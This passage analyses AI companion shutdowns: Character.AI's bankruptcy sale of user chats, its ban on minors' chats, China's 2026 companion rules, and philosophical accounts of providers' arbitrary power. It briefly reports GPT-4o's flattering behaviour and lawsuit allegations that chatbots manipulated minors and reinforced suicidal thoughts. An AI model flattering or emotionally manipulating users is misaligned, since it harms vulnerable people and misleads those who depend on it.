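Character.AI's failure is much better documented because it has gone through a court. The company filed under Chapter 11, a US procedure that lets a firm keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts or sells what it owns.

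爱范儿, citing Reuters, reports that Character.ai has about 12 million monthly users and loses $8 million to $9 million a month. Lawsuits over children's safety and copyright added to its costs. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, reported that the company's banker blamed litigation and regulation for deterring bidders.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
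| 12 October | Character.AI files for bankruptcy |
| 14 October | 39 states and the District of Columbia set out conditions for any sale |
| 4 November | The court approves rules for the auction |
| 14 November | The company names Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder for the app |
| 18 November | General deadline for objections; a privacy ombudsman is in place |
| 20 November | A larger group of states objects to the sale of the app |
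| 1–2 December | The company holds the auction and announces the winners |
| 7–8 December | Planned court hearing on the sale |
| 31 December | Approximate date on which the company expects to complete it |

Disney made the opening bid, offering $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology, but not for the app. On 15 October, Character.AI's lawyer told the court that nobody had yet bid to run the chatbot, according to a Reuters report cited by EshAlora (2026) in *What is left of an AI companion when its company goes bankrupt?*.

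Subscriptions stayed active, and the company said in *An Update on Character.ai* that it intended to warn subscribers before changing any paid features. For about a month, subscribers paid for a service that had no named buyer and that the company planned to wind down if it couldn't find one.

### Why users have little standing

Character.AI said in a court filing that it did not regard its past or present users as creditors (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*).

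A creditor is someone the company owes something, usually money. Bankruptcy law largely decides who gets paid, and in what order, when there isn't enough for everyone, so it gives creditors information and a say in the case. Character.AI owes a free user no money. If the service closed, a subscriber who had paid $100 for a year and had six months left might claim $50. Neither could normally claim anything for the loss of the AI companion.

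Most users of an AI service have no claim in its provider's bankruptcy, partly because of the terms of service. If the provider has reserved the right to end the service at any time, ending it doesn't usually break the contract, so the user has no debt to claim. People injured by the product may have a claim, because a court may award them damages.

Suppliers did better than users. The day after filing, the company asked the court to let it pay up to $2.5 million in old bills from the firms that store its data and run its platform, because it could not replace them. Users also benefited, since losing those firms could have wiped out their chats. But the difference in treatment fits Emerson's account of power and dependence, because a hosting company can stop the service by leaving and a single user can't.

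The company chose to tell users about the case through its blog, its community pages and the app. It counted about 163 million current and past users and said contacting them all, even by email, would be "cost-prohibitive". People who still used the app had a fair chance of seeing a link there, but someone who confided in a character in 2023 and then deleted the app was unlikely to be reading the company's blog, although her chats might still be on its servers.

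A user who did see the news would have found it hard to object. Objections had to be in writing, follow the court's rules and be copied to the lawyers for several parties, according to the court's instructions, reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* on 5 November. The general deadline was 18 November, but anyone objecting specifically to Smirks and Pangs had four days from the company's announcement to find out who they were and write to the court.

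### What the states asked for

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, took up users' interests instead. Two days after the filing, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court what they would want from any buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes their conditions in detail.

The states wanted the buyer to check ages with more than a self-declared birthday, restrict minors' open-ended chats and remove characters that posed as doctors, therapists or lawyers. They also wanted safeguards for users in crisis and an end to misleading claims about safety or about whether characters were human. They asked for a privacy programme, advertising opt-outs that worked across a person's devices, and limits on using chats to train models. Every user would also be able to delete their data before the sale.

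The data included what people, some of them children, had told AI characters about their mental health. The states argued that removing names would not make these chats anonymous, because a long conversation can reveal someone's job, home life and location.

None of these conditions would require a buyer to keep a character, its memory or its model unchanged. The states were trying to protect users from the service and from misuse of their data. Nobody had the job of representing users who mainly wanted to have the same companion in January.

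Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer users' data. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman. Such an ombudsman advises the court on which data a company can sell and on what terms. On 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. The Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November, 13 days before the auction, according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

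The law gives users less protection here than they might expect, because the bankruptcy safeguard depends on the provider's own promises. Bot Mutiny explains that it applies when a company has promised not to transfer people's data, and that Character.AI's policy made no such promise. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the company had promised consumers that it would not sell their data. Both could be right if the company had ruled out ordinary sales of data but allowed the data to be transferred with the whole business.

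Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of the states' nine conditions in the 48-page standard contract that the company drew up for bidders. The contract offered the assets "as is" and did not treat investigations by attorneys general as a serious problem with them. The court could still add privacy terms when it approved a sale.

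### What the buyer takes on

Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI named it as the opening bidder for the app. The company asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy. The judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Users could then at least find out who might soon hold their chats.

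Under the opening deal, Smirks and Pangs would have paid $10 million in cash and taken on some of the company's liabilities. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the deal did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections and did not limit how it could use the data or pass it on. The buyer also would not have had to honour requests to delete data, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice. By then 41 states and the District of Columbia had asked the court to reject the terms, or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information.

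Smirks and Pangs won the auction with its bid of over $32 million, and Disney got its licence for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company denied that it was selling user data "to a data buyer" and said the chats would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and histories without interruption.

That argument is serious because a companion someone has talked to for two years is not much use to her without the record of those conversations. A court could protect people who never agreed to the transfer by making the buyer ask everyone for consent again, but anyone who missed the email could lose a companion. If a user didn't reply, the account could stay locked until they came back and decided, which would reduce this conflict.

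The buyer gets the platform and adult users' accounts but generally not the old company's debts, because Character.AI is selling its assets "free and clear" of other people's claims. Creditors can seek payment only from the sale proceeds, unless the buyer has agreed to take on the liability. A family with a claim over past harm may therefore have no claim against the new owner, even though the service continues.

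The new owner must obey the law from the day it takes over, including state laws on companion chatbots. It has also said, through Character.AI's announcement, that it will maintain high standards of safety and privacy. But the announcement includes no minimum period for running the service and no promise to keep any particular model, so the new owner would still be able to revoke the service.

The states got part of what they wanted. Under the final terms, Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or the associated data. The cash part of the price still rose from $10 million to $24.7 million, probably because there was at least one rival bidder, so protecting these accounts did not deter every buyer.

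It is less clear how many children's chats this protects. By March 2025, people had opened more than 21.6 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. The states think many more minors passed as adults, because the company lacked adequate age checks until 2025. The states also wanted to protect chats that people had created as minors, but an exclusion based on users' present ages would miss chats from those who have since turned 18. Someone who was 16 in 2023 may be 19 now.

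Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models. Deleting a child's chats doesn't remove whatever a model learned from them. The states also asked the court to exclude models trained on certain kinds of sensitive data. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, had already gone further in 2022, when it made the diet company WW and its children's app Kurbo destroy models built on data from children under 13.

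For Character.AI's adult users, such an order could mean losing the model that shapes how their companions behave. Even a pause might endanger their access. If the company keeps losing $8 million to $9 million a month, it will lose roughly $21 million to $24 million between the filing and 31 December, nearly as much as the cash in the winning bid. A long investigation could produce better answers but leave the company unable to keep the service running. That risk does not justify approving a sale of data that the company had no right to collect, but a court order that protects some users may cause others to lose the service.

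*Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 6 December 2026 that a hearing on 7 and 8 December would decide whether the deals went through. If the court approves the sale but Smirks and Pangs doesn't complete it, another bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

On 25 November 2025, a year before the bankruptcy, Character.AI closed its main service to users it identified as under 18, who could no longer create chatbots or talk to them. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reports that they could still read their old conversations and that the company was working on other features for them, such as making videos and stories with the characters. Karandeep Anand, then its chief executive, said that for teenagers "chatbots are not the way for entertainment".

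The company was under heavy pressure, though the states describe the restriction as voluntary. Megan Garcia had sued it in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, alleging that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The parties have since settled. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued in January, after the ban, and accused the service of encouraging "suicide, self-injury, isolation, and psychological manipulation" and of exposing minors to sexual content. These are allegations, but a company that took them seriously had good reason to act before a verdict.

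Teenagers got about four weeks' notice, with a daily time limit in the meantime. This was better than what Replika's users got in 2023, and teenagers knew the end was coming while they could still talk to the characters. They could also still read their past conversations, so they didn't lose the whole record at once, though this was little substitute for someone who wanted a reply.

The posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected, probably from teenagers, help explain both the ban and the harm it can do. The company should worry about a user who has a panic attack because the site is down, but that user is also likely to take a permanent closure badly. For such a user, a gradual end makes more sense than an overnight ban or no ban.

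The states objected to the restriction because it covered only minors whom the company identified correctly, users could get around it, and it did not apply to a feature called Stories. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) adds that a future owner could reverse the restriction. A buyer would gain the same power the company used to impose it, so it may be less settled than parents think.

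If under-18 accounts don't move to the new owner, the sale could also end teenagers' access to the old conversations that the company had let them keep reading after the ban. The announcement of the auction result doesn't explain what will happen to accounts that don't move.

### China's rules of July 2026

In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued rules that took effect on 15 July. The rules ban services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships", as Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports.

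ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the rules in more detail. Services may not produce content that manipulates people's feelings in ways that could lead them into questionable decisions, or content that might trigger extreme emotions or unhealthy habits in children and teenagers. Services must also warn users against relying on them too much, and they may not aim to replace social interaction.

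On the day the rules took effect, ByteDance ended the companion feature in its assistant Doubao, and Alibaba did the same in Qwen. Tencent also closed a companion service.

The rules required the companies to avoid certain effects and give warnings, and the companies chose to comply by closing features. These accounts of the rules don't describe a ban on all AI characters, and ByteDance sent Doubao's users to another of its apps, Maoxiang, which is devoted to AI characters and stories. 爱范儿 attributes Doubao's decision to a change in the product as well as pressure to comply.

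A company might choose to close a companion service because "emotional dependence" has no obvious threshold and a warning may not prevent it. Doubao had 382 million monthly users by June, most of whom could presumably do without a companion, so ByteDance had a large business to protect from a dispute with regulators. The government did not have to order the closures to make them likely, since a vague rule can have this effect when the service it covers is a small part of a company's business.

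The official concern was harm to people's mental health and relationships, which the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, had reported on in April. Yolanda Ma, an expert on AI governance, told the Associated Press (AP) that China tends to regulate before problems arise, and mentioned suicides by young Americans who had used AI companions. She thought the rules were meant to balance the interests of companies, users and the guardians of minors. Many people in China suspect that the government also wants women to have more children, but the AP's report offers no evidence for this.

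Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days after losing him and never got to say goodbye. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she said. A 24-year-old postgraduate surnamed Li, who may be the same person, told Sixth Tone that her companion had helped her out of a spiral of self-doubt. She could understand the commercial and regulatory reasons for the closure, but felt that it was carried out bluntly, without regard for what users had put into their characters.

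The experience of another user, surnamed Chen, gives the regulators some support because it is close to what the rules describe as harm. In November 2025 she made a character based on her ex-boyfriend, using recordings of his voice. She and the character exchanged more than 35,000 messages. It was more attentive than her ex-boyfriend had been, and she began to value it above her memories of him. She called her use an addiction and said it made her cling to the past.

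Chen remained attached to the character after losing it, however. She joined a group campaigning for users' rights, tried moving her data to Maoxiang and paid for a new version of her ex on another platform. None of the replacements felt the same, and she said she would be very willing to pay if Doubao brought the feature back. Her case supports the view that such a service can create dependence, and suggests that closing the service may not end it. Other users may have got over the loss within a week, but journalists writing about grief are less likely to have met them.

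The companies differed most in the transition they offered. Alibaba closed Qwen's feature immediately. ByteDance stopped the conversations in July but kept the characters' data until 15 October so that users could save screenshots or text and rebuild their characters in Maoxiang. The two apps' servers are not connected, and 爱范儿 reports that users could not move a character with its memory intact. Users who rebuilt their characters found that the voice, reasoning and memory were different.

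The three months therefore helped people who wanted a record more than people who wanted a last conversation. Soulmate's users had only a week, but they could still chat with their companions during it. Since the government had published the rules in April, ByteDance could have allowed a few weeks of farewell chats, perhaps before 15 July, with warnings and a daily limit.

Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who researches AI companionship, wants platforms to give people ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters. She prefers better regulation of platforms to outright bans. The government could have followed her suggestions and still acted on dependence, and they might have served its purpose better. Sending grieving users to another app full of AI characters seems unlikely to reduce their dependence unless the new app is much more careful with them than the old one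 was.

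## When a provider's power over its users is arbitrary

A provider may have a good reason for closing a service, but its users may still object that nobody else had a say. People whose service has never changed can make the same objection, because the provider could change it at any time. This is a serious objection under what philosophers call the republican theory of freedom, which is named after the Roman republic and is unrelated to the US Republican Party.

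### A power that nobody uses

A slave in ancient Rome might have had a kind master who let him do as he liked. Romans still regarded him as unfree, because he could do so only while his master allowed it. Philip Pettit, a philosopher who helped revive this idea in the 1990s, uses the term "domination" for being subject to such power.

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit builds on Isaiah Berlin's metaphor of a free choice as one in which every option is an open door. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of the doors at will. Even if the doorkeeper never does so, people get through only because he lets them. A woman whose AI companion has worked well for three years is in a similar position, because the company that provides it could have cut off her access at any time.

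Pettit argues that people can object to power that is never used, because it still exists and they have reason to adjust to it. His test is whether people can look one another in the eye without the other's power giving them good reason for fear or deference. One of Eom and colleagues' interviewees reported that an AI companion company blocks its critics. A user who hears this might tone down her own complaint for fear of losing her companion, even though nobody has threatened her.

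### What makes power arbitrary

According to Pettit's 1996 definition, quoted in *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025), one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. In *Domination and Subordination*, a draft for a seminar at New York University, Pettit (2026) writes that someone interferes with a choice by removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option, or by credibly threatening to do so. OpenAI removed an option when it retired GPT-4o, and it arguably misrepresented one when another model answered subscribers who had selected GPT-4o.

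It is harder to define when a power to interfere is arbitrary. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argued that power is arbitrary unless something forces its holder to track the interests of the people under it. But people disagree about what those interests are. The campaigners for GPT-4o thought the model was good for them, while the OpenAI researcher Roon thought it only pleased them.

Pettit later put more weight on control, asking in *On the People's Terms* (2012) whether the people subject to a power have a share in controlling it. The 2026 draft uses "arbitrary" to mean only "unchecked", so anyone can judge whether a power is arbitrary without judging whether its holder uses it well. OpenAI's decision to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o was reasonable, but users could welcome it and still object that they could have done nothing about an unreasonable one.

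Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), defines domination as dependence on a social relationship in which someone else wields arbitrary power. Domination therefore requires dependence, an imbalance of power, and arbitrariness. Cotton, in *Lovett’s Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice*, explains that dependence is a matter of how hard the weaker party thinks it would be to leave. A difficult boss doesn't dominate an employee with a private fortune who can easily do without the job. Lovett considers power arbitrary to the extent that it isn't constrained by effective rules, procedures or goals known to everyone.

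In *Does domination require unequal power?*, MacRae discusses whether the imbalance of power needs to be a separate condition. If a user could harm a provider as much as it could harm her, she could keep its power in check by threatening to retaliate, and it would be hard to call that power arbitrary. In practice, a single user can do far less harm to a provider than it can do to her.

Whether a power is arbitrary can depend on the definition used. Suppose a published law ended every AI companion after two years, and courts enforced it strictly. This would not be arbitrary by Lovett's definition, because everyone would know the rule and nobody could bend it. It would be arbitrary by Pettit's 1997 definition if the law ignored users' interests, and by his later definition if users had no share in controlling the law. Most actual disputes are easier to judge, because a provider that can rewrite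 its own terms does badly by all of these definitions.

Robert Goodin gives a narrower account in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), which asks when one person can exploit another's dependence. There are four conditions:

- Power in the relationship is unequal.
- The weaker party needs what the stronger one supplies to protect a vital interest.
- The weaker party can't get it elsewhere.
- The stronger party has discretion over whether to supply it.

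If any one of these conditions is missing, the stronger party can't exploit the dependence. Goodin used this account to defend welfare benefits that people receive by right, which leave them as needy as before but take away officials' discretion. Goodin's conditions fit a patient who has nobody to read a hospital letter to him and relies on an app to explain it, but not someone who simply enjoys talking to a character, even if losing it would hurt. Lovett's conditions could cover both people.

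### Four cases

Lovett did not write about these cases, so the entries in the table are judgements about how the three conditions apply.

| Case | Dependence | Imbalance of power | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika removes erotic role-play without notice (2023) | High for people attached to one companion | Large: a user could complain or cancel | High: the company chose the change, its timing and whether to explain it |
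| OpenAI retires GPT-4o in ChatGPT with 15 days' notice (2026) | High for some subscribers, low for most users | Large, although protests had won a delay | High: the company set the date and nobody could make it reconsider |
| Character.AI sells its app in bankruptcy (2026) | High for long-standing users | Large: most users had no claim in court | Lower for the sale, which a judge must approve; high for how the service runs |
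| China's rules lead companies to close companion features (2026) | High for some users | Very large between the state and any user | Mixed: the state published its rules in advance, but users had no control over them |

Replika's users and GPT-4o's subscribers were in more similar positions than the difference in notice suggests. The fifteen days' notice mattered because it gave subscribers time to save their conversations and say goodbye, but OpenAI did not have to defend its reasons to anyone who could overrule the decision.

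The court makes Character.AI's power over the sale less arbitrary by Lovett's standard, because the company can't sell the accounts on whatever terms it likes. By Pettit's later standard the improvement is small, since the court's procedure mainly protects creditors and gives users very little control. If nobody had bid and the money had run out, users would have suffered the same loss, but it would be odd to say that anyone had exercised power over them by closing the service.

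The Chinese state told companies what to avoid, but the companies still had some discretion, since Alibaba and ByteDance ended their companion features on very different terms.

Pettit has a separate test for the state. People who dislike a decision, such as a plan to build a prison near their homes, should have good reason to think it was just tough luck and not the result of an official's hostility. They have this reason only if citizens share control over the state on equal terms, for instance through elections, independent courts and protest. Chinese users had about three months' warning of the rules but could not vote out the government that made them. A democratic state could pass identical rules and meet Pettit's test, although its users would miss their companions just as much.

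### Who dominates when AI is involved

Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, argues that the people who develop and deploy an AI system have power over anyone who needs it to reach a goal. Maas is mainly concerned with systems that help decide who gets medical care, credit or public benefits, which people can't realistically avoid. The argument is weaker for companion apps because nobody has to use one. It becomes stronger once someone depends on the app, or when an employer or a hospital chooses the service for them.

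Explaining a system does not by itself make the power behind it less arbitrary. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2024) compares the developer to a dictator who tells his subjects exactly when, how and why he will interfere with them. They are better informed, but they still can't make him consider their interests. Consulting users has the same weakness if the company chooses whom to invite and what to do with their answers. Maas wants laws that give people the power to insist that developers consider their interests.

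Others disagree about who or what dominates users. Hamilton argues that algorithms and the companies that develop them dominate users by shaping what they do and think, and that national governments struggle to hold multinational companies to account. Hamilton also describes Sparks and Jayaram's contrary argument that an algorithm can't dominate anyone because it has no will. On this view, a company that can make an AI companion turn cold might dominate the user, though the companion itself does not. Automated decisions could even reduce domination by leaving less to an official's mood or prejudice, provided that people can challenge the results.

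Maas traces the problem to an underlying economic order that lets companies release new technology before the law has caught up. He focuses on this order partly because it can be hard to say whom a particular company dominates, or since when. He draws on a puzzle about a mugger in a park, who has power over his victim, though it isn't clear whether he already dominates everyone in the park when he walks in. Looking at the background rules avoids this question. If every provider may change its service at will, someone who leaves one revocable service can only move to another.

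According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit and Lovett think that only agents, including organised groups such as companies, can dominate people. On their view, an unjust economic order makes it easier for agents to dominate but does not itself dominate anyone. For AI services, their view and Maas's lead to similar advice, because a law that limits what every provider may do changes both the structure and each company's power. The views differ more over a company that behaves well in a badly regulated market. On Maas's account, its users might still have a complaint, though mainly against the legislature.

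The encyclopedia also warns against what philosophers call cheap domination. If a theory implies that everyone is and always will be dominated, it can't treat domination as an injustice. Maas's view comes close to implying this, since Maas thinks the problem affects every citizen of a digital society. But a widespread problem isn't necessarily inevitable, and Maas believes that better laws could reduce this one.

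### Consent, competitors and constraints

Users who agree to a provider's terms do not thereby control how it uses the power those terms give it. The same is true of Klein and colleagues' franchisees. Pettit gives the example of an employee whose boss may fire people for their political opinions. She chose the job, but even if her boss lets her speak freely at election time, she depends on the boss's permission to do so.

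Consent counts for more when the user keeps control. Hamilton repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who is grateful to someone for locking the drinks cupboard. A man who sets his companion app to stop at midnight, and can change the setting the next day, is in a similar position. If the company imposed the same limit on every adult, it might help some of them, but they would not control it.

Rival services protect users better than consent does. Cotton points out that in a perfectly competitive labour market a worker could resign without losing anything, so under Lovett's theory the employer would not dominate them. Users are close to this position when they choose a first AI companion, but no longer once they are attached to it. *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination* (2025) considers competitive markets alongside cooperatives and publicly owned alternatives. A cooperative could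 help even users who cannot leave, because they would have a vote.

Providers are also constrained, since they have to pay for computers, obey the law and keep their suppliers. Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees, and that it decreases as interfering becomes more difficult or dangerous for the stronger party. But a constraint protects users only if it stops the provider from interfering with them. High running costs, for example, give a company a reason to retire an old model. Cursor's dependence on OpenAI exposed Cursor's users to a second company's decisions instead of protecting them. Law is more promising because legislators can write it with users in mind.

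The comparison with an ordinary shop is harder to answer. A bakery that closes does not dominate its customers, because they can buy bread elsewhere and the bakery is only taking back an option it gave them. An AI provider could say the same. Maas's quick reply is that people interfere whenever they could supply what someone else needs and choose not to. But this seems too broad, because a baker who retired would then be interfering with everyone who liked the bread.

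A better reply is that the AI user is not back where she started, because she can't take everything she has put into the service with her. This also gives the provider power before it closes anything, because it can tell users to accept new terms or lose their accounts. A bakery that tried this would lose its customers to the bakery down the road, but for a dependent user it is a credible threat to remove an option, which Pettit lists as a kind of interference.

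### Kolodny's challenge

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that people mainly object to having another person set above them, which he calls subordination. He thinks republicans have identified the wrong complaint. Pettit sets out this argument and replies to it in the 2026 draft.

Kolodny holds that only individual people can stand above or below one another, and that it is "a kind of category mistake" to rank a person below a collective body. If so, Replika could not subordinate its users, although the people running it perhaps could. Kolodny also counts it as a form of submission to be grateful to someone for not using their power over you. A subscriber who thanked Sam Altman for bringing back GPT-4o might be an example.

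Kolodny also thinks that inequalities of power are less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when they are brief, cover a small part of life or are easy to escape. For most people a chatbot subscription is limited and easy to cancel, which is a good reason not to describe their situation in language borrowed from slavery. But someone deeply attached to one companion can't easily leave. Kolodny and Lovett would therefore worry about many of the same users, even though they disagree about what is wrong.

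Pettit agrees that a company can't outrank a person. He thinks this is a reason to keep the idea of domination, since companies can still have power over consumers. He illustrates the difference between subordination and domination with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Torvald could end her subordination by being entirely well disposed towards her and perhaps regretting his power, but he would still dominate her, because she would depend on his goodwill lasting.

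Kolodny's other objection is that republicans worry about mere possibilities. Any group of strangers could join forces against someone, so it seems that everybody is always dominated. Pettit replies that domination requires an actual agent that knows it has the power. In October 2026 Character.AI existed and knew that it could delete its users' companions. Smirks and Pangs did not yet exist, so users faced only a risk that such a company would later gain this power. Pettit thinks people should worry about such a risk in proportion to its likelihood, but that they have a further complaint about a power someone already holds.

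This convincingly answers the objection that domination is everywhere, but it does not settle how much an unused power matters when it concerns something minor.

### Where the idea fits badly

Pettit regards domination as clearly objectionable only when it affects basic liberties, the choices people must be able to make to live well in their society. His examples include communicating, associating with others, managing one's own affairs and making contracts. Since these liberties depend partly on technology, access to some AI services could become necessary for exercising them. A freelancer's main tool, or an app that a disabled person relies on to communicate, is already close to necessary. It is much less clear that talking to an AI character counts as associating with anyone.

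The idea also fits children badly. Pettit describes a free society in terms of adults who can run their own lives. It would be strange to object to Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors on the grounds that 14-year-olds had no control over it. For children, it makes more sense to ask whether the company must answer to parents, courts or regulators for how it treats them.

Another difficulty is that many retirements harm users only as a side effect. According to Hamilton, Pettit's early account requires a more or less intentional attempt to make someone's choices worse. A passenger who happens to take a stranger's favourite seat on a train does the stranger no injustice. OpenAI did not retire GPT-4o to hurt its admirers, but unlike the passenger, it knew after the protests of August 2025 what the retirement would do to them. Pettit's 2026 draft also mentions the power to act with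 "negligent indifference" to other people's interests, which describes a careless retirement better.

Lovett's theory gives an implausible result for a provider that ignores its users completely. Cotton explains that Lovett finds domination only in a social relationship, where each side's best course depends on what the other does. Cotton imagines a factory that pollutes a poor farmer's land and will not stop for any plea, threat or payment. Since nothing the farmer does affects the factory, they have no social relationship, so on Lovett's theory there is no domination, although the farmer has obviously suffered an injustice. By the same reasoning, a company that would retire a model whatever its subscribers did would dominate them less than one that sometimes relented. Most providers respond to their users when they set prices and choose features, so the problem rarely arises in such a pure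 form.

### What each remedy changes

Portability reduces dependence. If a user could take her companion's memory and personality to another service, she would lose less by leaving. Her old provider could still change anything it liked, but it would have less power over her. Portability would be little help to someone who wanted the original model and could not get it elsewhere.

Notice, reasons and a right of appeal limit arbitrariness mainly in combination. Notice gives people time to prepare, reasons give them something to challenge, and an appeal lets someone outside the company delay or reverse a bad decision. Without the appeal, the provider is much like Maas's candid dictator. Maas suggests a similar outside check on the design of AI systems. The law would require an independent party to take part in the design, advise on whom to consult and verify that the developers had taken the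 answers into account.

Continuity duties narrow a provider's power. If the law required a company to keep a paid model available for a year, the company could not retire it in the sixth month, whatever its reasons. The user would depend on the model as much as before, and the company's other decisions would be no less arbitrary. This is similar to Goodin's argument for benefits by right, which remove the provider's discretion but not the recipient's need.

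None of these remedies does much about the imbalance of power between a company and one user. Users can reduce it by acting together or by owning the service as a cooperative. The remedies don't have to prevent a provider from responding quickly to danger. The law could let a company withdraw a harmful model immediately and require it to justify the decision afterwards.

Many providers would rather promise to behave well than accept a duty. Altman promised "plenty of notice" for GPT-4o, and OpenAI broke that promise, but in republican political theory the problem existed before the breach. A provider that can withdraw a promise whenever it likes has as much power as it had before, so its users are safe only as long as its intentions last. They are in the same position as people whose master has announced that he intends to remain kind.

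Such a promise can still be worth having, because companies keep many of their promises and a developer who plans around a published retirement date will usually be right to do so. Someone who cares more about how people fare than about who has power over them could reasonably be satisfied with that. On Kolodny's view, the goodwill of those in charge can remove the complaint about subordination altogether.

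Promises can also help under Pettit's theory. Pettit thinks that when two arrangements involve equal domination, the one with less actual interference is better, so if two companies have the same power, the one that uses it less is better. Pettit also accepts that social norms and the fear of losing people's esteem can sometimes restrain the powerful well enough without a law. A public promise adds to this pressure, because customers and journalists can point to it when the company breaks it, but the pressure is weakest on a failing company. A promise in a contract that the provider can't change alone is more reliable, because users could enforce it even if the company no longer wanted to keep it.

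## Notice, reasons and a way to object

Providers often change AI services without proper warning. In 20 of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues collected, the provider had not told users enough beforehand about what would change, how much and when. Five of the 11 withdrawals came with adequate notice, but none of the five restrictions on conversation topics did.

### What a useful notice contains

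A user should be able to tell from a notice whether the change affects her and what she can do about it. The table compares two invented notices about a companion app that is moving to a new model.

| Question | Vague notice | Useful notice |
|---|---|---|
| What changes? | "We're improving your companion" | A new model will write the replies, and the tone may change. Names and saved memories will stay. |
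| For whom? | Not mentioned | Everyone on the free and monthly plans |
| When? | "Soon" | 1 March |
| Why? | "To give you a better experience" | The old model costs us four times as much to run |
| Is it permanent? | Not mentioned | Yes, we will not bring the old model back |
| What can you do? | "Contact support with any questions" | Use the old model until 1 March, download your chats, or cancel and get a refund |

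Notice also helps people who can't do anything about the decision. Someone who knows that the model behind an AI character has changed won't spend her evenings rewriting the character's description to find out what went wrong.

How much time people need depends on what they have to do. A few days may be enough to say goodbye. The companion user would need 20 hours to re-enter her history elsewhere, or about three weeks at an hour an evening. The copywriter has 50 hours of prompts to rewrite and test, which would take ten weeks at five hours a week, about as long as the charity with the hospital letters needed. A provider can't know every user's plans, but it can set an end date that allows time for the slower tasks and let everyone else leave earlier.

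### Whether a warning helps

In *No Time to Say Goodbye* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 26 people interacted with an immersive AI companion. The interaction ended suddenly for some and after a warning for others. Those who were warned felt less loss, and the difference was largest for sadness. After a statistical adjustment, the warning accounted for about a quarter of the remaining variation in loss, which is a large effect. If warnings made no difference, chance would produce a result this strong about once in 90 experiments.

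The warning helped most when people felt a strong bond with the companion, lowering their sense of loss by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 for the others. But if the researchers divided the participants evenly, each comparison had only six or seven people on each side, so the true difference between the groups could be much smaller. The researchers also found no short-term commercial drawback, though a study of 26 people could easily miss one. An experiment can't reproduce the loss of a companion that someone has talked to for three years.

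Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, looked for evidence about real AI companions in five Reddit forums. They used a language model to search 307,717 posts for any that might be about an ending, whether a closure, a changed model or the user's own decision to leave. They then read about 800 posts, stopping when they had found nothing new in two consecutive rounds.

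Many of these users thought of their companion as separate from the company's technology. When the companion turned cold after an update, they concluded that the real one was still there, trapped behind a filter, and tried to get it back. They pasted in old chats, looked for ways around the filter or moved the character to another service. One user kept reloading an archive of letters and conversations while knowing that "she will glitch, and die again", and called this an addiction.

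People who thought the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. People who had ended the relationship themselves were also more likely to do this, though the researchers found fewer of them. One of them had set strict rules that allowed no last message and no replacement character.

These posts give providers a good reason to tell users whether a change is permanent. After GPT-4o returned in August 2025, for example, subscribers could reasonably believe that the model's future was still open. But the posts don't prove that certainty brings closure. Someone who decides to leave may already be ready to, and someone still trying to repair a companion has more reason to post and ask for help.

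Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose four design principles for companion apps:

- Give users a clear ending, and let them start it themselves.
- Make room both for mourning and for moving on.
- Present role-play as practice for dealing with people.
- Guide users towards human relationships.

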